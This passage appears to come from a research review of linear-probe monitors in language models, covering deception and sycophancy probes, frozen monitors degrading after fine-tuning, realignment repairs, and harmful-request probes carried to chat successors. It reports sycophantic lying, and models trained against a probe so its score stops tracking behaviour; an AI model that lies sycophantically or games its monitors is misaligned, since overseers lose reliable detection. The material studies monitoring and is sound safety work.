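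For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they look almost opposite, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995. The second dimension barely varies, so the probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first, where their weights are the same.

Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions but varied along fewer than 100 in this data. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the ordinary cosine. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

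Three of the same researchers later explained this close fit. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compare a transferred probe with a reference probe trained on the target data. The AUC depends on the transferred probe's d′ through the formula in the opening section. They show that if the classes are balanced, the scores follow bell curves and the reference probe is nearly perfect, the cosine depends on d′ too:

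cos_Σ ≈ d′/√(4 + d′²)

At a d′ of 0, 1 and 2, the AUC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, and the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71. These pairs of AUC and cosine values lie almost on a straight line, so the R² of 0.98 is mostly a mathematical regularity and adds little evidence about truth in particular. The same relationship held with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition tested, including probes that classify gender, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06.

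The relationship weakens when the reference is a difference-of-means probe (R² of 0.79) or when one class is much rarer than the other, as lies would be in real traffic. Training the reference probe also requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, and anyone who has those could measure the AUC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful as a warning that two probes with a low ordinary cosine won't necessarily disagree. Many claims that two concepts are separate, including several about refusal, rest partly on low ordinary cosines.

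### Deleting directions to see what remains

For more direct evidence of general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues deleted directions from the activations in stages. Their procedure, Stratified INLP (for iterative nullspace projection), repeats the train-and-delete cycle with which Boxo and colleagues counted deception directions:

1. They ran the cycle on all the datasets together until they had five general directions.
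2. They did the same for smaller groups of datasets, such as definitions, empirical facts and fiction, to remove directions that only some kinds share.
3. They trained probes on each dataset separately, using whatever information was left.

The first general direction classified every kind of statement, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 for logic to 1.00 for hiding insider trading. Most directions from the last step were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on all the others. Llama-3.3-70B therefore contains some information about sycophantic lies that doesn't help detect other lies. This information could represent sycophantic lying itself or the conflict between the user's answer and the model's, which occurs in every lie in this dataset but in none of the honest replies.

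The researchers used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept in one step, to look for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. They erased one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the others. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, but it transferred well to some kinds and failed on others, depending on which kind the researchers had erased. They then fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts used by different combinations of datasets. Most of the capacity went to parts shared by three to six datasets, and little went to parts that were fully general or fully specific.

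The general direction may also matter less to the model's behaviour than the specific ones. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. Monitoring could still suffer after an update, because further training may not preserve a direction that the model makes little use of. Nobody seems to have tested whether general directions survive updates less well than specific ones.

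### Other evidence on sycophancy and lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share mechanisms. In 12 open models, the attention heads that responded most to a user's false belief had a median overlap of 67% with those that responded most to a plain false statement. Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the lower transfer in the earlier study to probes that fit features of one task along with the signal common to both. The facts probe in the example above does the same, so this explanation is compatible with the spectrum hypothesis.

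The two studies ran different tests, however. Pandey's positive examples are prompts in which the user is wrong, and the probe reads them before the model replies. They get the same label whether the model is about to correct the user or give in. The probe therefore detects that the user is wrong, and a monitor built on it would flag honest corrections as well as sycophantic lies. Pandey doesn't propose it as a monitor and estimates that a monitor would need an AUC of about 0.9 at a low false-positive rate.

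Pandey also trained two chat models to disagree with mistaken users. After preference training on 1,000 pairs of replies, the sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. The AUC for transfer from sycophancy to lying barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. A model can therefore become much less sycophantic with little change in this AUC, which weakens the case that the geometry explains the behaviour. But this training was brief and changed only a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that full post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods.

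Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a similar separation with a different kind of sycophancy, in which a model backs down from a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. In Gemma 3 4B, steering along a truth direction made answers more accurate but didn't make the model back down less often. Steering along a sycophancy direction reduced the rate of backing down from 40.7% to 34.4%. The two sets of probe weights had an average cosine of −0.22, though this is the ordinary cosine, with the weaknesses described above. The experiment used only chat models, so we can't tell from it whether post-training caused the separation.

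Differences between prompts could account for some of the poor transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions that truth probes learned. On several sets of facts, probes trained without the instruction did much worse on prompts that included it. In the data from Ying and colleagues, most of the plain statements follow the request "Please tell me a fact," while the sycophantic lies are answers to multiple-choice questions that follow a biography. Base and chat models get the same two formats, so format alone can't explain why transfer is worse in the chat model. Format could explain the difference if post-training makes models more sensitive to it, which is plausible because post-training teaches models to follow instructions.

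Sycophancy may also need to be divided further. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but from layer 14 onward the activations separated all three perfectly. A monitor trained on models that defer to experts might therefore miss a model that gives in for another reason, even if their replies look similar.

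### A frozen probe on the same change

None of these experiments tested the same deployed monitor before and after an update. Ying and colleagues fitted new probes to each version of the model, so their result concerns how well probes trained on plain true and false statements detect sycophantic lying in that same version. A probe frozen before the update could do worse than the refitted ones, because its direction might no longer separate true from false statements as well in the chat model, even for ordinary facts.

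Post-training doesn't seem to make existing truth probes much less accurate, at least on ordinary facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to the official chat version. On each of six sets of statements, the old probes' accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of new probes trained on the chat model, and on three sets the old probes did better. On statements about which country a city is in, the old probe was 95.9% accurate and the new one 94.7%.

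Together with the drop in sycophancy detection in the same 8-billion-parameter model, this suggests that a frozen truth probe could still pass a test on facts after post-training while getting worse at detecting sycophantic lies. This is an inference from two studies with different probes and prompts, and nobody has yet tested one frozen probe on both facts and sycophantic lies. A monitor's owner would also normally train it on one chat model and reuse it on the next, which is usually a smaller change than going from a base model to a chat model.

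## Frozen monitors after quantization and fine-tuning

Developers often modify a model after building a monitor for it, either to make the model cheaper to run or to adapt it to a new task. Duan trained probes on two chat models, froze the probes, and measured them again after 12 routine updates to the models. Compressing a model did almost no damage to the probes, but even light fine-tuning often damaged them.

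### Twelve updates and four monitors

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run, but it adds small rounding errors. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

Duan tested twelve updates to the model. Five were quantization methods, and six came from three LoRA adapters: one for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests, and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights, which should give the same model apart from rounding. The twelfth update was a QLoRA version of the adapter for refusing unsafe requests.

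The models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each, Duan trained four monitors that read the last token of the prompt:

- one for harmful requests
- one for personal data, such as private details in otherwise similar text
- one for high-stakes situations, trained on synthetic prompts from matched templates
- one that Duan calls "refusal compliance"

The last monitor's name is misleading. Its data come from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones resemble unsafe ones. The labels record whether a request is really unsafe, not whether the model refused it. Because the monitor was never trained on refusal, its stability doesn't support Duan's conclusion that retraining a behaviour need not make the monitor for it stale.

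Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using a different random 85% of the training data for each probe. Each test of one probe on one update is a "cell". The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three of the quantization methods were not available for Gemma, which leaves 2,520.

Before the main run, Duan set two criteria for failure. A cell counts as a large drop if its AUC falls by at least 0.05, and as an operational failure if its AUC ends up below 0.70. Every probe started with an AUC of 0.75 or higher.

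### Compression against fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cut-off for a large drop. When Duan varied the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization caused large drops in less than 7% of cases, and every kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%. The difference appeared in both models. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes and apparently preserve the activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

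The 2,520 cells provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. The five probes at each layer share most of their training data and all of their test prompts, and the separate and merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same cells. Duan's confidence interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, is too narrow because it treats all 720 cells as independent, even though the experiment used only two models and three adapters.

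The 43% also isn't the chance that a carefully built monitor would fail, because Duan counts every layer equally, while someone building a monitor would choose a good layer. Duan's probes were trained on at most 595 examples, in a space of 3,584 dimensions for Qwen, so they could easily have relied on directions that happened to fit the training data. Shire and Kim trained their probes on 3,200 prompts and averaged over tokens. Their probes, like those Tsatsos tested, kept their AUC much better on publicly released successors.

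QLoRA looks worse than LoRA in the table, but some of the difference probably comes from the training data. The QLoRA row contains only the safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over all three adapters. Harmful-request monitors degraded mainly after safety training and barely changed after the privacy adapter. Duan takes the difference as a sign that quantization becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning, but a fair comparison would use the same adapter in both rows.

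The good result for quantization may not hold for other kinds of compression or other monitors. Shire and Kim cite a study in which a frozen harm probe with a fixed threshold flagged a smaller share of prompts after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Duan cites evidence that compression can damage SAE features even when the model still predicts text about as well as before.

### Differences between monitors

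Duan's rates for each monitor cover all 12 updates. But only 16 of the 768 large drops followed quantization, so the rates after fine-tuning must be considerably higher. They can be worked out from the totals to within a few percentage points:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only | Median recall lost at 1% false positives | Median recall lost at 5% |
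|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | 6.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | 10.0 points | 8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 31% | 11.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Refusal compliance | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |

The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but it lost more recall at 1% false positives than any other monitor, so a small change in AUC can be a poor guide to the change in recall. The recall figures at 1% are noisy because a test set with about 150 negative examples allows only one false positive at that rate. For refusal compliance, the median recall loss at 5% false positives amounts to missing one more unsafe prompt out of about 60.

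The recall figures also assume that someone sets a new threshold for each updated model. If the threshold stays frozen, Duan's AUC criteria can miss large changes in the false alarm rate. Shire and Kim applied the criteria to their own 18 tests of released models and found no stale probes. Yet the false alarm rate at the frozen threshold had at least doubled in ten of the tests and fallen by more than half in another. Checking only for an AUC drop of 0.05 would have missed all 11 changes.

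### Whether narrow concepts are more fragile

The personal-data monitor did far worse than the others, accounting for 179 of the 231 operational failures. Its AUC fell below 0.70 in 43% of its cells after fine-tuning. Duan suggests this is because the concept is narrow. A detail such as whether a text contains an actual phone number might lie along a direction in which activations vary little. Fine-tuning might disturb such a direction more easily than the direction for a broad concept like harmfulness.

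When a concept splits, one response is to train a separate probe for each subtype. If narrow probes are more fragile than broad ones, the owner would have to check and repair them more often.

Duan acknowledges a confound in this result. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions, the privacy adapter and its merged copy, directly trained the model to handle text with personal data. But these two conditions can't account for most of the failures. They make up 120 of the monitor's 420 cells after fine-tuning, and at least 344 of the 420 had large drops. Even if all 120 failed, at least 224 of the other 300 did too, or about 75%. In Duan's later experiment on repairing monitors, this monitor's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates tested, including safety training.

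A better objection is that the personal-data monitor was weak to begin with. The same 0.05 drop in AUC is a larger loss of signal for a monitor that starts higher. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.993 to 0.943 cuts d′ by 36%, from 3.46 to 2.23, while a fall from 0.848 to 0.798 cuts it by 19%, from 1.45 to 1.18. The refusal-compliance monitor therefore had to lose much more of its signal to count as a failure. The personal-data monitor also started closer to 0.70.

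Starting quality doesn't fully explain the differences between monitors either. Dividing the median change by the median starting value gives a loss of roughly 31% of d′ for the personal-data monitor, compared with 8 to 12% for the other three. It still looks the most fragile, but its proportional loss is three or four times that of the others, a smaller gap than the sevenfold difference in the rate of large drops.

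The idea about narrow concepts remains possible but largely untested. Duan tested only one clearly narrow monitor, which also differed from the others in its data and starting accuracy, and did not measure how much activations vary along its direction. A proper test would be to train several probes on the same text, for categories such as "personal data", "contact details" and "phone numbers", and compare how much accuracy each one loses after the same update.

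### A second test with XSTest

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated part of the experiment and got different results for the monitor that had been most stable. They trained probes on XSTest at the same six layers, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples. Half the examples were safe requests with their original replies, and half were unsafe requests with one of five stock refusals.

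These are the average changes in the ordinary frozen probes, in hundredths of AUC:

| Update | Examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 256 | −9.3 | −4.8 |
| QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −5.8 |
| LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −8.1 |
| LoRA | 512 | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The smaller updates used 256 examples once, in batches of eight, so 32 adjustments to the adapter were enough to cause most of this damage. Doubling the number of examples didn't consistently make it worse. A monitor is therefore worth testing even after a short training run.

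Duan did not use the 3-billion-parameter model, but both studies used the same 7-billion-parameter model and XSTest prompts. In Duan's repair experiment, the median loss on XSTest was only 0.001 to 0.010. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Bakker and Louizos average over layers, and one very bad layer can lower an average considerably but might hardly affect a median. The training data could also matter, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and the fine-tuning taught the models to begin many replies in nearly the same way.

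The same kind of monitor for unsafe requests can be stable after one safety update and lose much of its accuracy after another. Shire and Kim found a related effect in their LoRA experiments on Mistral-7B, where safety training changed the false alarm rate more than the same amount of general training did.

With matched training data, QLoRA did slightly more damage than LoRA in two of the four comparisons and less in the other two, so the results also don't support the idea that QLoRA is especially damaging. Quantization alone changed AUC by at most 0.003 on the larger model. On the smaller one, it lowered average AUC by 0.023 or 0.036, mostly because of a single layer.

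Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that uses several layers together and describes each prompt by its distances from a fixed set of reference prompts. Its average loss was never more than 0.042.

### Evidence that the signal moved rather than disappeared

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the distinction, which Duan calls erasure, or because the model now encodes it along another direction, which Duan calls drift. To tell them apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, which points to drift.

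Duan found similar losses with three separately trained safety adapters, so the result doesn't come from one unlucky training run. The losses also aren't limited to probes on the last token of the prompt. In 12 cells where probes read the model's reply, the AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The sample is small, but the larger drop is worrying because most deception monitors have to read replies.

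Larger changes to a model can leave a concept readable too. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a 2026 study that included the open model OLMo-3, fitted new truth probes after each stage of post-training. These probes had lower error than those fitted to the base model, at both model sizes and with every amount of training data tested. This is good evidence that post-training didn't erase the concept of truth in general, but it doesn't show whether the probes still worked on sycophantic lies.

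*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how far post-training moves a probe direction for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In OLMo, the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the post-trained model's was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Across the later stages of post-training, the cosine was at least 0.998. Nearly all the movement for this concept therefore came in the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example replies.

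These tests don't rule out that a concept split as well as drifted, and Duan reports only one overall AUC for each monitor. XSTest divides its prompts into 18 categories, so one could compare results across them, but a 30% test split leaves only seven or eight prompts in each, far too few for a convincing check.

### Realignment

If the signal has only moved, it should be possible to translate the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates and keep using the old probe. Duan tested this kind of repair, which needs no new labels but does require access to both models:

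1. Collect a set of prompts that are not in the monitor's test data. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run each prompt through the old and new models, and save the two activations from the same layer and token.
3. Find a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ into a close approximation of the old activation x.
4. From then on, multiply every new activation by A before giving it to the frozen probe.

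Multiplying by A need not add any work while the monitor is running, because

w·(Ax′) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + b

The realigned monitor is therefore a linear probe with new weights, Aᵀw, which the owner can compute once. Realignment derives these weights from the old ones and A, the matrix that relates the two models. Refitting would instead learn them from labelled examples on the new model. The same matrix can be used for every monitor at the same layer.

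The matrix A has nearly 13 million entries for the Qwen model, so an ordinary least-squares fit could easily match the sample prompts but work badly on others. Duan doesn't say how the matrix was fitted. Shire and Kim tried two standard methods: ridge regression, which penalizes large entries, and the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections and so preserves all distances between points.

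Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal compliance. The more demanding options (adjusting the scores, using a few labels and retraining the probe in full) were never needed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would compare on harder cases.

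A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass by recovering to 0.71. But the best label-free repairs did much better, returning AUC to about its level before the updates. It reached 0.853 to 0.861 for personal data, compared with 0.855 originally, and 0.954 to 0.958 for harmful requests, compared with 0.951. The probes got much worse when Duan used random rotations or paired activations from different prompts, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the models.

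The realignment result is stronger evidence for drift than the refitted probes alone. A refitted probe might succeed by using a new signal that happens to match the labels. Realignment doesn't use the labels, so it can't select for such a signal and can only reconstruct the one the old probe used.

A monitor may not work at its old threshold even after its AUC is repaired. Shire and Kim measured the false alarm rate after realignment in three groups of nine cases. With ridge regression, the rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5, in either direction, in all 27 cases. With Procrustes, this happened in six, four and three cases in the three groups. Ridge regression tends to predict values closer to the average, which might narrow the spread of the scores and change how many reach the threshold. Choosing the threshold again on stored harmless prompts, which also needs no new labels,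 brought the average false alarm rate in the first group back to within about 4% of its target.

Realignment can also fail to restore the ranking. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 in which realignment often closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes levelled off below the refitted probe or did worse than the frozen probe without realignment. The matrix might also be inaccurate for a rare subtype if the unlabelled prompts contain no examples of it.

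### Predicting which monitors will fail

Testing every monitor after every update can take a lot of work, so Duan asked whether one could predict the failures instead. The predictor uses only what is known before anyone tests the updated model: the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements such as how far apart the two classes are in the old model's activations.

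To see whether it could handle new situations, Duan held out part of the data and compared its predictions with those of simple lookup tables. A lookup table might predict, for example, that a probe will lose as much AUC as others did after the same kind of update. The figures below are rank correlations between predicted and actual losses, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship:

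| What was new to the predictor | Best lookup table | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The predictor beat Duan's margin of 0.05 in every test except the one with a new model. That test is the most relevant to other people, who will usually have a model that wasn't in the study. It was also the hardest to do well, because there was only one model to learn from and one to predict.

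The results for new updates are probably too favourable. When Duan held out a separate LoRA adapter, its merged version stayed in the training data, and the two versions had almost identical losses. The test with a new family has the same problem, because separate and merged LoRA count as two families. The predictor could learn from the near-copy in a way the lookup tables could not.

Even the lookup tables did fairly well, partly because quantization and fine-tuning differ so much. The more detailed measurements added only a little. In a separate comparison, the predictor reached a correlation of 0.669 using basic descriptions of the model, monitor, update and layer, and 0.703 using all its inputs. Its average error was about 0.024 in AUC, roughly half the size of a large drop, so it is more useful for ranking monitors than for declaring one safe. When only 30% of the cells could be checked,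 it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing cells. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

Once an update is available, measuring how far a direction has turned is not a reliable way to judge its effects. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of 20 fine-tuned models with those of the chat models they came from. Among versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine between the directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. It was only weakly related to how much less safe the models had become, and some models with a cosine near 1 had become substantially less safe. The study measured the models' behaviour rather than a monitor's accuracy, but it shows that two updates of the same general kind can have very different effects.

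### When the probe's score is part of the training

In all the experiments so far, the fine-tuning did not use the probe. Developers can also train a model on a probe's score, so that it learns to produce activations the probe rates as harmless or honest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared frozen probes with probes that were repeatedly refitted as the model changed. In the harmfulness experiments, the frozen probe stopped tracking behaviour, and its score improved much more than the model did. Probes refitted during training stayed informative, and the model's behaviour improved with them. In both cases, new probes trained afterwards could still detect the concept. A good score from a frozen probe is therefore poor evidence about a model trained to satisfy that probe.

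## Harmful-request probes carried from a base model to its successors

Tsatsos found that the AUC of probes for harmful requests hardly changed after the training that turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model. One might expect this training to do much more damage than 32 small adjustments to an adapter, which can be enough to damage a frozen probe.

### Four base models and eight successors

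The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has a chat model from its own developer and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, training each base model to imitate about 800,000 samples prepared with a much stronger reasoning model.

Tsatsos trained a logistic-regression probe on each base model, then applied it to both successors with the same weights, layer and input scaling. Every model received the prompts without a chat template, so each successor processed the same tokens as its base model.

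The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Tsatsos sorted XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, such as homonyms, historical events and privacy, and kept the safe types together with their unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group.

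Holding out whole groups of prompts tests how broad a concept the probe has learned, as well as whether it transfers. A probe that had only learned to tell killing a process from killing a person would be little use on questions about privacy. In the base models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on held-out groups, so one direction works on kinds of prompt that were missing from the probe's training data. Running the same probe on a successor shows whether it still works on them. If distillation had made a model represent privacy questions separately, the AUC on that group could fall while the AUCs on the others stayed high. However, the groups differ mainly in why a safe request looks dangerous, so they don't test every kind of harm.

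| Base model | Successor | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Turn of the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
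| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The safety direction in the last column is the difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts. It turned by 17° to 35°, while the old probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos also trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic requests. On OR-Bench, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

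On every successor, a new probe beat the old one, by 0.006 to 0.033. Comparing the old probes' scores with their scores on the base model doesn't show this loss, because unsafe prompts had become slightly easier to separate in the successors. The new probes scored higher there than the old probes had on the base model. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the old probe scored 0.027 higher than it had on the base model, but still 0.025 lower than a new probe.

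Other studies support this. When Shire and Kim refitted probes, AUC rose in all eight comparisons of base and chat models, by a median of 0.006. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, by Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), gives earlier evidence that base-model information survives. Their probes, trained to predict a base model's answers to factual questions, could also predict the chat version's answers to the same questions after a jailbreak overcame its refusal. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, separability was rising long before post-training. The error of truth probes on the smaller OLMo-3 model fell from 0.286 early in its initial training to 0.111 in the finished base model.

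The averages can also hide a decline in one group. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for each family, the old probe's AUC fell by only 0.019 on average on the distilled Llama model. But it fell by 0.125 on historical events and 0.062 on privacy, so AUC on the other six groups must have risen slightly on average. The drop on historical events justifies a larger test of that group, but with only 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts, it doesn't show that the model had begun to represent historical questions differently.

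Any two of the eight tests share six of their seven training groups, so Tsatsos's confidence intervals are too narrow. Even those intervals include a loss of 0.045 on the distilled mathematics model.

### What a rotation should cost

A turn of 35° sounds large, but simple geometry predicts only a modest loss. Suppose the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts in the successor are a distance D apart, and the prompts form a round cloud with standard deviation σ around each average. The best probe points straight from one average to the other and has

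d′ = D/σ

Now suppose the old probe points in a direction at an angle θ to that line. Measured along the old direction, the averages are only D·cos θ apart. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The old probe therefore has

d′ = (D/σ)·cos θ

and keeps a share cos θ of the separation.

An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.33. A 30° turn multiplies d′ by 0.87, lowering it to 2.01 and the AUC to about 0.92. Recall falls more, from 50% to 38% at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

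The old probes did better than the formula predicts on all four distilled models. They scored AUCs of 0.875 on the mathematics model, 0.897 on Llama, 0.903 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.942 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with predictions of about 0.83, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.93 based on the new probes' average scores. Tsatsos calculates that the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles.

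Tsatsos's explanation is that part of the turn is at right angles to the probe's weights, so it doesn't affect the score. This explanation is not quite complete, because a new probe could use the extra difference between the classes to outperform the old one by a wider margin. The old probe keeps more than cos θ only if a new probe can't easily use that difference, for instance if activations vary a lot in that direction for other reasons.

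Suppose safe and unsafe prompts differ by 2 units along one direction, and training adds a difference of 1.15 units at right angles to it, which turns the safety direction by 30°. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, a new probe reaches a d′ of 2.31 and the old probe still reaches 2, which is 87% of the new probe's d′. If the standard deviation in the added direction is 3 instead, noise hides most of the added difference. The new probe then reaches only 2.04, and the old probe's d′ of 2 is 98% of that.

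The evidence for this effect is thin. Only the mathematics model's result was clearly above the prediction on its own. The chat models kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two. The angle also didn't predict which probes would lose AUC. The experiment suggests that cos θ gives a rough idea of the possible loss, but measuring the actual loss still requires running the old probe on the new model.

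### Whether harmfulness turned more than other concepts

To test whether distillation had changed how the models represent harm in particular or had shifted all their representations, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every way of dividing the eight groups into two sets of four. The other three labels were whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it has a capitalized word after the first word, and whether it is longer than the median.

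In three families the safety direction turned more than all 35 group directions, and in the mathematics model it turned less than all of them, but the margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family. When Tsatsos corrected for noise in the estimates, the cosines changed by no more than 0.03.

A turn of 30° to 35° is therefore ordinary for a direction in these models after distillation. Unlike the much larger turn of the refusal direction between some base and chat models, it is not a sign that harmfulness has split or that training affected it more than other properties. The controls measure only angles, so they don't show whether probes for those other properties would also have kept their AUC.

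### Harm or alarming words

A probe could also transfer well just because it detects words such as "bomb". Every successor has to represent the words in a prompt, so such a probe might still work after almost any update. One can check for this with a *text-only baseline*, a classifier trained on the same prompts and labels but given only the text, not the activations.

Tsatsos's best baseline was a logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters, weighted to give common sequences less influence. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length alone. The base models' probes beat it in every held-out group, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. These probes still scored at least 0.872 on the successors, so more than vocabulary transferred.

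The advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench, where the baseline scored 0.640 and the base probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The margin for Llama was only 0.03. At their default threshold of zero, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, and 59% to 81% of the toxic ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the high false-positive rate on requests that only sound harmful.

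Distillation made the false alarms more frequent. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless requests on the distilled models, although AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. Shire and Kim found an even larger jump with a threshold set for 1% false alarms. At a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged rose from 5% to 48% when the chat model replaced the base model.

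A threshold chosen on one set of prompts also worked badly on another. Tsatsos's threshold caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This may exaggerate the difference between the two sets, because Tsatsos seems to have chosen the threshold on the prompts that trained the probes. A probe with thousands of weights and 450 training examples can give those examples much more extreme scores than it gives new prompts. At the AUCs in the table above, a threshold that caught 90% of new unsafe XSTest prompts would probably be below zero, but Tsatsos's must be above zero, since it caught fewer toxic prompts than the default threshold of zero. A monitor's threshold should come from prompts that were not in its training data.

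Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report more pessimistic results for harmful-request probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models to separate ordinary instructions from harmful requests. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a simple word-counting classifier often exceeded 95%. When the researchers trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on another, AdvBench, the probes caught at most 43% of the requests and in one case only 0.4%.

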